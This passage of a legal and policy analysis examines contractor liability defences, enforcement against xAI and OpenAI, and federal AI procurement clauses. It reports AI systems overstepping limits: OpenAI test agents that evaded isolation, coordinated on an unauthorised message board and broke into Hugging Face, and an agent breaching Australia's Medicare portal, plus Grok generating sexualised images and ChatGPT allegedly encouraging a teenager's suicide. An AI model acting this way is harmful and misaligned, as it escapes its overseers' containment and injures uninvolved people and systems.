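In a second, harder case, the Pentagon orders a version of a model that identifies hostile vehicles in drone video. It specifies a low confidence threshold for alerts, because in combat officials would rather have false alarms than miss an attacker. During an exercise in the United States, the system flags a farmer's truck and a drone injures the driver. He sues the developer, arguing that the threshold was unreasonably low.

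Here the defence might succeed, because an official chose the feature the driver is complaining about. The developer would still have to prove that the model met the specification. This is harder to prove for a model than for a hatch that opens the same way every time, because a model makes errors at some rate. If the specification allowed two false alarms in every hundred alerts and the delivered model produced five, the developer would not meet the second condition. The developer would also lose the defence if it knew from its own tests that the model confused farm trucks with military ones at dusk and had not told the Pentagon.

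A vague specification may not be enough to support a defence. The disputed version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, for example, contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates". A court could reasonably doubt that an official who approved that phrase had considered any particular danger.

### One model for both markets

Many real disputes would fall between these two cases, because the public and the government often use versions of the same model. If an agency simply buys the commercial version, the defence should fail under the stock-helicopter example, even when the injured person is a government employee. The outcome is less certain if officials test the model before approving it, as the Pentagon does with each new version of Claude. Approving a model that passes a test is different from choosing its features, but Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, feared that contractors would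 need only a "rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect.

A developer could also change a shared model at the government's request. Suppose the military asks for fewer refusals, and the developer makes the same change to its public chatbot because maintaining two versions costs more. If the chatbot then gives a teenager dangerous advice, the developer could cite a real government specification. The defence should still fail, because the government did not require the developer to sell that version to the public. But the developer would argue that forcing it to keep two versions would raise the government's price, the kind of cost that concerned Scalia.

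Firefighting foam is probably the closest precedent. 3M made foam to a military specification, and military bases and civilian airports used such foam. Water suppliers and states later sued over the chemicals it left in drinking water. In 2022 a federal judge, Richard Gergel, refused to accept the *Boyle* defence without a trial. The specification called for a broad class of chemicals rather than the particular ones at issue, and the parties disputed whether 3M had told the government everything it knew. In 2023 3M agreed to pay public water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

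Freshfields' *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026) advises contractors to negotiate specifications that will help defeat claims by third parties. An AI company could follow this advice by asking an agency to write the model's existing features into the contract. An agency that depends on the company has little reason to refuse, since the extra wording doesn't harm the agency and mainly hurts people who might sue later. Dependence could in this way weaken private suits without anyone deciding to treat the company leniently. The agency could instead use the contract to make the company give up the defence.

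### Secrecy, indemnity and emergency orders

Four other protections could matter to an AI supplier, each with its own trigger.

| Protection | What triggers it | Effect on an injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| State secrets privilege | A department head formally claims that evidence would endanger national security, and a judge agrees | The court excludes the evidence, and may dismiss the case if it can't continue without it |
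| Public Law 85-804 | An agency agrees, to help national defence, to cover an "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risk named in the contract | The claim continues, and the government covers losses beyond the company's insurance |
| SAFETY Act | The Department of Homeland Security has approved an anti-terrorism product, and its secretary finds that an act of terrorism occurred | Damages can't exceed the insurance that the department required |
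| Defense Production Act, section 707 | The company complies with an order under the Act | The company owes no damages or penalties for what results from complying |

Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but a contractor may benefit most from it. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, and said it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. The government joined the case to ask for its dismissal, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed it in 2010 by six votes to five. The injured driver in the drone example could lose in the same way if the specification were classified.

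The SAFETY Act has a second level of approval that creates a presumption that the *Boyle* defence applies, even for sales to private customers. This could help a company selling AI that screens stadium crowds for weapons, but it would not apply to an ordinary injury caused by a chatbot.

Section 707 has the broadest wording of the four, but its clearest use is as a defence against customers whose orders a company delayed to serve the government first. If Pete Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic, the company could have argued under section 707 that it was not liable for harm that followed from obeying him.

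### Are the defences justified?

The case for *Boyle* rests on cost and fairness. Scalia expected contractors to raise their prices to cover lawsuits, so taxpayers would pay for decisions for which the government itself cannot be sued. Some contractors might refuse the work. The PSC (2025), a trade association for government contractors, told the Supreme Court in the GEO case that contractors do vital work and increasingly face lawsuits over federal programmes. After *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence companies were likely to reconsider their prices. It also seems unfair to make a manufacturer pay for a risk that it disclosed and an official knowingly accepted.

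Brennan answered that Congress had resisted a long campaign by contractors for such a defence, and that unelected judges should not have created one. He also found the argument about prices weak, because if contractors pass on nearly all their legal costs, the threat of a lawsuit should have little effect on how they behave, and there is less reason to protect them.

The argument that lawsuits would raise the government's prices is even weaker for AI that a company sells to everyone. Taxpayers could bear almost the whole legal cost of a weapon that only the government buys. But if federal agencies account for 5% of the sales of a shared model, and the company spreads its legal costs evenly across its customers, agencies would pay about 5% of those costs, which is a poor reason to deny a claim by a child who used the public version.

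Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor*, asks who bears the loss when contractors' projects fail and people are hurt. Where *Boyle* applies, the injured person often does, because the government is also immune for the same decision. Indemnity under Public Law 85-804 handles this better, because it protects the contractor from ruin and still lets the victim collect. It also makes the government pay for the risks it chooses, but it gives the contractor less reason to be careful.

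## Enforcement against xAI and OpenAI, two government suppliers

Contractor defences would rarely protect xAI or OpenAI from claims by people injured by their public chatbots, so accountability depends largely on who decides to act against the companies. Since mid-2025, both have sold AI to the federal government while facing accusations of serious harm to people outside it. Civilian agencies use OpenAI's models heavily and barely use xAI's, yet federal officials have publicly put more pressure on OpenAI, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of dependence would predict.

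### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's tools for making and editing images to everyone on X, Musk's social network. Users soon found they could reply to a woman's photo, ask Grok to undress her, and get a realistic fake. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X with Grok from 29 December to 8 January (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

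The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The figure of 23,000 images of children is based on only about 100 images in that sample, so sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. "Sexualised" also includes images that the law does not forbid. Even half the estimate would be a shocking number of images for eleven days.

xAI first limited the tools to paying users, which Virginia later complained "simply made that generation profitable", as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Later tests found that Grok could still produce sexualised images in some circumstances.

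Private plaintiffs sued almost immediately. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in mid-January over fake images of her, according to Delouya and Gold in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. Three teenagers in Tennessee also sued. Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that abusers had turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos into sexual images.

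### The first official responses

Federal and state enforcers received the same request on the same day, which makes their responses easier to compare. On 5 January the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general, urging them to act against xAI. The letter, in *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026), repeated a warning about Grok's image tools that 15 groups had sent the previous August.

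Foreign governments acted first. By 13 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation, according to WYSU (2026). *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and that the European Union also opened an investigation. French prosecutors had been looking into X since early 2025, so the search was not purely a reaction to the images.

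California acted nearly as quickly. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January (Insurance Journal, *California Attorney General Issues Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Two days later he demanded that xAI stop and gave it five days to explain what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). On 23 January a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general made similar demands (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

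No federal agency appears to have announced a case against xAI over the images, though members of Congress from both parties objected. María Elvira Salazar, a Republican who had led the House bill on fake intimate images, told X to take the images down immediately, and her Democratic co-sponsor, Madeleine Dean, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate, according to techyes (2026). NCOSE, an anti-pornography group popular with conservatives, also asked both agencies to investigate.

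Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its use of Grok. On 12 January, the day Britain opened its investigation, Pete Hegseth announced that the department would deploy Grok later that month.

### Did any agency stop using Grok?

After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) abruptly dropped it from a planned offering to federal workers, according to Belanger (2025), in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*. GSA did not publicly confirm this. It told FedScoop that it was evaluating many models and that the process was "ongoing and adaptive".

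The pause lasted only weeks. GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back as soon as possible, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of WIRED's reporting. In September GSA announced a OneGov deal for Grok at 42 cents per agency, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reported. Hardly any agency could have depended on Grok by then, so the pressure to restore it is better evidence of political favour than of dependence.

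No agency seems to have paused its use of Grok after the image scandal. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), GSA had already kept Grok off USAi, its shared platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. A GSA team also told senior officials in a report that Grok showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" when it ran without extra safeguards. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its list of approved products.

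GSA could act quickly when the president wanted it to. It announced Anthropic's removal the same day he ordered agencies to stop using Claude, as GSA (2026) later recounted.

Most civilian agencies would have lost very little by dropping Grok. Reuters reviewed the agencies' 2025 AI inventories and found more than 400 uses with a named supplier.

| Supplier | Named uses in the 2025 inventories |
|---|---|
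| OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Google and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

xAI's three were small tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. Staff at two other agencies used Grok for minor tasks such as first drafts and social media posts. The inventories are incomplete, since agencies often left the supplier's name blank, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be a clerical accident. The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok-based product in the spring because it did not meet requirements, according to one of Reuters' sources. Interest did not vanish after January, though. The government's personnel office disclosed that it was using Grok, and the Treasury said it was exploring the chatbot, FedScoop reported.

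The inventories leave out the Pentagon, where Grok became much more important. Officials there had several warnings. In November 2024, a classified National Security Agency review found that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not have. Matthew Johnson led the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, and his team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. He stepped down in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Two Democratic senators also wrote to Hegseth. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked what restrictions the department placed on AI, and Senator Warren's office (2026) questioned giving Grok access to classified systems.

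xAI had accepted the clause allowing all lawful uses, which Anthropic had refused, so it became more useful as the Pentagon removed Claude. By June, the Pentagon was citing Grok's role in military strikes to the court in the Southaven case.

On 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian workers could now use them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Grok reached the platform seven months later than Hegseth had promised, but the department does not seem to have quietly held it back over the images, because ChatGPT arrived on the same day.

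### Advocates' requests to the budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for how agencies use AI, could have suspended Grok across the civilian government. In August 2025, more than 30 groups asked OMB to block Grok, according to Axios (2025). They wrote again in October, and a third time after the image scandal.

Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* asked OMB to suspend the OneGov deal while checking whether Grok met the government's rules. The letter also called for an investigation into how officials had approved Grok, a public finding on whether it complied, disclosure of its safety tests, and an explanation of the legal basis for keeping it.

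They do not appear to have received any of this. In July 2026 Public Citizen filed a Freedom of Information Act request for OMB's records on Grok. It wrote in *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use* (2026) that, to its knowledge, OMB had not published any finding or completed review.

OMB's rules gave the groups' argument about the images only limited support. The rules tell agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot reduce enough, but they govern the agencies' own uses, and the strictest apply to high-impact ones. GSA's deal covered two text-based reasoning models, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, according to GSA (2025). An official could therefore decide that the harm from images undressing people, however bad, came from a product the government had not bought.

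The groups had a stronger argument about accuracy. A presidential order requires agencies to buy models that are truthful and politically neutral, and Grok had produced Holocaust denial. According to the letter, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified in September 2025 that a model producing such content would violate the order. OMB could have applied that rule without deciding anything about images.

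### The Oregon and Virginia suits

Oregon and Virginia sued under ordinary consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026, almost eleven months after the images began to spread. Oregon alleges that Musk's companies misrepresented Grok's safety, hid risks they knew about and engaged in "unconscionable" practices. This approach avoids some difficult questions about who legally made each image, because a state can instead try to prove that the companies misled their customers.

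Some of the states' evidence comes from Grok's published instructions, which, according to Virginia, told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The states also point to the "spicy" mode that xAI advertised. Oregon alleges that xAI skipped industry-standard precautions such as adequate pre-release testing and independent evaluation.

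Oregon also cites xAI's reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation. The company had sent more than 135,000 since the start of 2025, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to use. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats the rise as a sign of poor safeguards, though better detection could explain part of it.

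xAI, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames its users. It said that people who made the images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its protections, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. In July it sued one such user. This defence would be more convincing if the first wave of images had required much skill to produce.

Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 1% of the estimated 3 million images as wilful violations, the penalty would be $75 million, less than 0.01% of the $1.75 trillion valuation at which SpaceX was planning to go public. Oregon is seeking "significant new protections" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*), which matter more than the penalty. A court could order xAI to block such images for the public without changing the version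 that soldiers use. The military's need for Grok is therefore a poor excuse for federal enforcers not to have brought a similar case.

### The Justice Department's support for xAI in Minnesota

Minnesota tried to prevent this kind of harm by banning AI "nudify" tools, and xAI challenged the ban in federal court. In August the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The department had also intervened on xAI's side in the Southaven pollution suit, so it had backed the company in two environmental or consumer protection disputes within about two months.

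The administration opposes state AI laws in general, regardless of which companies benefit. In December 2025, before the image scandal, the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department might therefore have backed another company in the same position. But the order also told officials to exempt child-safety laws from a federal law they were drafting to override state AI rules. Supporting a challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudify tools is somewhat inconsistent with that exemption, although the ban presumably protects adults as well as children.

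Oregon and Virginia are less exposed to this campaign because their consumer laws apply to every business. The Justice Department can't easily describe a ban on misleading customers as an AI regulation.

### ChatGPT's young users and the FTC's study

OpenAI's government business and its legal troubles have grown together.

| Period | Action against OpenAI | Government purchases and use |
|---|---|---|
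| August 2025 | A 16-year-old's parents sue over his suicide | GSA offers agencies ChatGPT for $1 |
| September to November 2025 | The FTC questions seven chatbot companies; seven more private suits follow | The health department gives its staff ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | | The Pentagon signs a deal for classified networks |
| August to October 2026 | Senators open inquiries; the FTC investigates and sends a subpoena | GenAI.mil adds ChatGPT; GSA signs a deal to 2028 |
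| November 2026 | California sues | |

The 16-year-old was Adam Raine, who had talked with ChatGPT for months before he died in April 2025. His parents alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. Seven suits followed in November. They involved four deaths, only one of them of someone under 18, so the alleged danger is not confined to minors. Florida brought its own suit in 2026.

The FTC has been slower to act on harm to young users. In a 2025 study, it asked seven companies how they tested companion chatbots and protected children, but the study does not appear to have led to a penalty or lawsuit against any of them.

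In autumn 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation, prompted at least partly by recent safety incidents. The FTC has moved from studying chatbots to investigating OpenAI, but only after a different kind of harm alarmed officials in Washington.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had not agreed to take part.

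The first reactions in Congress came from both parties. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, proposed adding rules on containing AI models to the pending FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", complained about redactions in its report, and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He also objected that outside investigators had seen too little of what happened (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

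ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its investigation and published report. The senators can demand documents and embarrass a company, but they can't fine it or remove it from a contract.

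The Senate inquiries became public on 10 September, the same day GSA announced its new deal with OpenAI. The timing by itself does not prove that the two were connected. The old deal was due to expire on 30 September, and a GSA official had discussed new offers weeks earlier, as Will noted. GSA and the Senate are also in different branches of government. But the deal does show that the break-in was not enough to make GSA let the discount lapse.

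California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Federal prosecutors would have a harder job because the main federal hacking law is aimed at people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to carry out the attack. Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive who is held liable "when AI goes rogue", and federal law does not give a very clear answer.

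Nobody in government appears to have proposed excluding OpenAI from contracts over the break-in. OpenAI had published much of the evidence itself, so an official could at least have asked whether the company was responsible enough to remain a supplier. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic on the basis of a four-page memo. But the exclusion rules favour a company that reports a problem and tries to fix it, so an official acting in good faith could reasonably have left OpenAI alone.

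### The Medicare portal and the European Commission

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which made Australia a victim of the company's agents as well as a possible regulator of them. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government began planning stricter rules, but nobody appears to have announced a penalty.

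The European Commission has more powers than most US enforcers. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' internal tests outside the law, which may give them a good defence. If the Commission goes ahead, it will have opened a formal case about five months after the Hugging Face break-in.

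### Did less dependent enforcers act sooner or harder?

The answer is yes for xAI, but not clearly for OpenAI.

| Company | Enforcer | Reliance on the company's AI | Strongest known step | Time after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Malaysia and Indonesia | None known | Temporary block | About two weeks |
| xAI | California | None known | Demand to stop | 18 days |
| xAI | Oregon and Virginia | None known | Lawsuits | Almost 11 months |
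| xAI | Federal government | Very low in civilian agencies, growing in the military | No known case over the images | |
| OpenAI | FTC | High across federal agencies | Subpoena | About three months |
| OpenAI | California | Some, through discounts open to states | Lawsuit | Four months |
| OpenAI | European Commission | Unclear | Investigation planned | About five months |

The times for OpenAI run from the Hugging Face break-in. Measured from the first teenage suicide case, the FTC would look much slower.

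The xAI rows fit the theory except in their timing. In January 2026 federal agencies did not depend on Grok. Civilian staff hardly used it, and the military's classified systems ran Claude. Hegseth wanted Grok, but the military could have done without it. Dependence may explain some federal restraint since the spring, when the Pentagon was replacing Claude, but it can't explain the government's silence in January, at the height of the scandal.

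OpenAI's case challenges the theory in a different way. OpenAI accounted for 78 times as many named uses as xAI in the agencies' inventories, yet the FTC sent it a subpoena. Some of those uses run through Microsoft, so the count overstates how directly agencies rely on OpenAI, but even a tenth of OpenAI's total would be far more than xAI's three.

However, investigations do not interrupt the government's supply of AI, and dependence should matter most for remedies that do. So far, no federal agency has tried to exclude either company from federal contracts or to shut off a model that the government and the public both use. This is consistent with dependence discouraging such remedies, but also with ordinary caution, since officials almost never exclude large companies for harming the public.

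### Party politics and favour towards Musk

Politics explains the treatment of xAI better than the government's dependence on it does. Musk had worked for the president, and the White House reportedly told GSA to restore Grok. The Pentagon's spokesman called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies, which sounds more like pride in a favoured business than concern about losing a supplier.

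The states divide only partly by party. Democrats brought both November suits, but Republicans from states such as Utah, Idaho, Kansas and Oklahoma signed the earlier letter from 35 attorneys general, according to the list in the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. But signing a letter takes far fewer resources than suing. Florida, which sued OpenAI, did not sign the letter. It hosts many of SpaceX's launches, so it may have had an economic motive for not signing.

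Favour towards Musk cannot explain all of the FTC's decisions. The FTC included xAI in its 2025 study. It later investigated both Anthropic, which the president had attacked, and OpenAI, which had a good relationship with the Pentagon. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems, and xAI does not seem to have had a similar incident. The FTC may therefore have been responding to the type of harm.

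### Gaps in federal law

Federal enforcers had a partial legal excuse in January. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Prosecutors could charge individuals immediately, but platforms had a year before they had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, as CyberScoop explained. That duty began on 19 May 2026, according to FTC (2026). The removal duty applies to images already posted, and doesn't clearly stop a company from offering a tool that makes them.

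The FTC then announced that it had begun enforcing the law and had sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The Record noted that enforcement began six months after the Grok scandal. In March, FTC commissioner Mark Meador had called the removal rules a top priority, and CyberScoop suggested that xAI could become one of the first major tests because people were still using Grok to make such fakes. If the FTC penalises small nudify sites for ignoring removal requests but spares X for doing the same, there will be much stronger evidence that X receives special treatment.

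The gap only partly excuses the FTC, which has long had the power to act against companies that deceive consumers. Oregon and Virginia sued on similar grounds. Both states relied heavily on journalists' investigations, so much of the evidence was public.

The FTC has another source of leverage over X, a privacy order from 2022. X has asked the FTC to end the order, arguing that it gets in the way of AI work, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). The FTC opened the request for public comment on 3 June. If it ends the order, it would lose a means of supervising the company when that supervision seems most useful.

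A fairer defence of the FTC is that enforcement takes time. FTC investigations are usually confidential and often last more than a year, so the agency may already be investigating xAI over the images. Eleven months is also short compared with earlier cases. BP, for example, remained eligible for federal contracts for over two and a half years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Oregon and Virginia were able to prepare cases within eleven months, but that does not prove the FTC has decided against one.

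### Other governments as customers

States and foreign governments also have a stake in AI suppliers. California has access to the ChatGPT discount and collects taxes from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. It may well stand to lose more from OpenAI's decline than most federal agencies. It sued anyway, which suggests that moderate dependence does not stop an independent and politically ambitious attorney general from suing.

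Ukraine's armed forces rely on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which gives European governments a less obvious reason to avoid a conflict with Musk. France and the European Union still acted against X. Malaysia and Indonesia had an easier choice because their own agencies did not need the chatbot they blocked. Low dependence may explain how quickly they acted, but so may their strict pornography laws and greater willingness to block websites.

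### Officials' stated reasons

No document has surfaced in which an official cites reliance on Grok as a reason for holding back over the sexualised images, or reliance on ChatGPT for holding back over teenage deaths, Hugging Face or Medicare. The Justice Department's filing in Minnesota deserves the closest reading because the department had to give a court its reasons for siding with xAI over sexualised images.

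Among the disputes with xAI, the Pentagon cited its need for Grok only in the Southaven pollution case, so officials are willing to make that argument when a case threatens a model's electricity supply. They had less reason to make it in the dispute over the images, since nobody was asking a court to shut off the military's version of Grok.

The lack of a document is weak evidence either way this early. The emails about HSBC became public only after more than three years, and only because a congressional committee pursued them. Public Citizen's request for OMB's records may turn up something sooner, but it covers only Grok and asks mainly for final decisions, while an official worried about losing a supplier would more likely have said so in a draft or a phone call.

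## Contract terms that could preserve accountability

An agency has the most power over an AI supplier before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another company. Federal rules direct agencies to use some of that power to make it easier to leave the supplier later. The rules do much less to tie a supplier's contract to any harm its products do to the public.

### The budget office's two memoranda

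In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main rules for buying AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as portable data and transparent pricing, and must let the agency test the system regularly. These requirements apply to contracts put out to the market from 30 September 2025 and to older contracts extended after that date.

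The memorandum exempts national security systems, including the classified systems where the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace. It also exempts ordinary commercial software with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

In a memorandum, OMB asks agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using an AI system. Its examples are changes in cost, agency needs, vendor demands and model performance. An official could add injuries to the public, but OMB does not suggest it. The memorandum also excludes assessments of an AI product that agencies carry out because its maker is the target of an enforcement action. This exclusion leaves regulators free to investigate, but it gives the buyer no instructions for when an investigation has started.

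The later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out the presidential order on truthful and politically neutral models. Vendors must supply at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

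That link to payment is the strongest enforcement tool in either memorandum, but it targets ideological bias. OMB could extend it to consumer safety by changing the requirement that triggers it. The documents may already help injured people a little, because a company that told an agency about a danger in its model would find it harder to deny in court that it knew.

Merve Hickok objected in Lawfare that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. OMB asks agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable, though agencies should do so before extending a contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

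### The General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA has written a more detailed clause for the contracts it manages. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), appeared in March and covered every contract for AI capabilities. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that this draft would have barred a model from refusing government work because of its maker's own policies. After industry protested, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) and took comments until 3 August.

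GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from the agency's regulations without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause has been mandatory for new contracts since 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of approved suppliers in November, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA still intends to hold a formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, but has not given a date.

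Most of the clause serves other aims. It protects government data, limits foreign control over models, and carries over parts of the order on ideology. A few provisions bear on accountability:

- The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed this only until the supplier had dealt with a performance problem.
- The supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes it less truthful.
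- The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".
- If the government terminates for cause, the supplier owes some of the cost of removing its product.

The power to suspend use is broad, because an agency doesn't need to show that the software failed. It could suspend a chatbot because the public version had harmed teenagers. The power to test is also broad, so an agency could check how a model responds to a user who seems to be 14. But the clause doesn't require an agency to suspend or test anything, and an agency that is happy with its software has little reason to do either.

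The clause also expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The June draft had exempted models embedded in common commercial products, and many agencies get OpenAI's models through Microsoft Copilot.

GSA capped the supplier's duty to pay for removal at 25% of the value of the affected order. The supplier would owe up to $5 million on a $20 million order, but only up to 12 cents on an order at Google's promotional price of 47 cents. An agency that accepts a nearly free product therefore gives up nearly all of this protection, even though the product may cost as much to remove as an expensive one.

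### Terms that make leaving easier

HHS staff lost their Claude chats and coding projects in March 2026 because nobody had arranged an export. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) quotes GSA's June draft, which required the supplier to let the government export its documents, interaction history and knowledge bases in standard formats, to provide tools for moving them, and to charge no extra fees that would hinder the transfer. The draft counted prompts and logs as government data, so the agency would own those too. Will's account of the final changes doesn't mention these terms, so they probably survived.

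Another provision in the June draft could weaken accountability. It required the supplier to permanently delete all government data, including backups, when a contract ended, unless the contracting officer directed otherwise. The supplier had to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but investigations often take longer. The Coalition, a trade group for companies that sell to the government, asked for an exception where the law requires a company to keep records. The group was mainly worried about its members' legal exposure, but the exception would also protect evidence that a regulator or an injured person might need.

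Agencies need to keep their tests too. OMB tells them to evaluate AI with their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. If an agency has 500 real questions with checked answers, it can use them to test both its current model and a possible replacement.

A yearly rehearsal would show an agency how long it would take to switch suppliers, which portable files alone don't show. The agency could move one real task to another company's model for a week, run its tests, and record the hours and errors. The contract would require the current supplier to deliver a full export for the exercise and answer technical questions at a price agreed in advance. Neither OMB nor GSA requires this. OMB tells agencies to work with the vendor on the handover once they have decided not to extend the contract, which is late to find out that the export doesn't work.

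The GSA clause contains a similar arrangement for when a company changes its own model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends this arrangement to private buyers because it combines notice of the change, access to the new model, and tests that the buyer runs. An agency could use the same arrangement to try a competitor's model.

A contract with one company can leave room for a second supplier by avoiding minimum spending, exclusivity and discounts that grow with the company's share of the agency's spending. An agency could go further and reserve, say, a tenth of its AI use for another company. Some staff would then have to use a tool they like less, and the agency would have to maintain two sets of security approvals, but it would have staff who already knew how to use the replacement. OMB encourages competition but doesn't require a second supplier.

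Promotional prices need limits because they can make the more expensive supplier look cheaper. Suppose Company A offers its model for $1 in the first year and $12 million in each of the next two, while Company B charges $6 million a year throughout. A is about $6 million cheaper in the first year but costs $24 million over three years, against $18 million for B. If A doesn't have to state its later prices, the agency can't make that comparison. A contract could require the supplier to commit to a renewal price from the start, and to keep the old price in place long enough for the agency to hold a competition.

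A footnote in OMB's 2025 memorandum suggests favouring vendors that charge uniform public prices and avoid "exclusive discounts" that encourage an agency to concentrate its spending. Four months later, GSA announced AI deals at a dollar or less, which are hard to reconcile with that advice. But the footnote only lists practices that agencies can consider when comparing offers, so GSA didn't break a rule.

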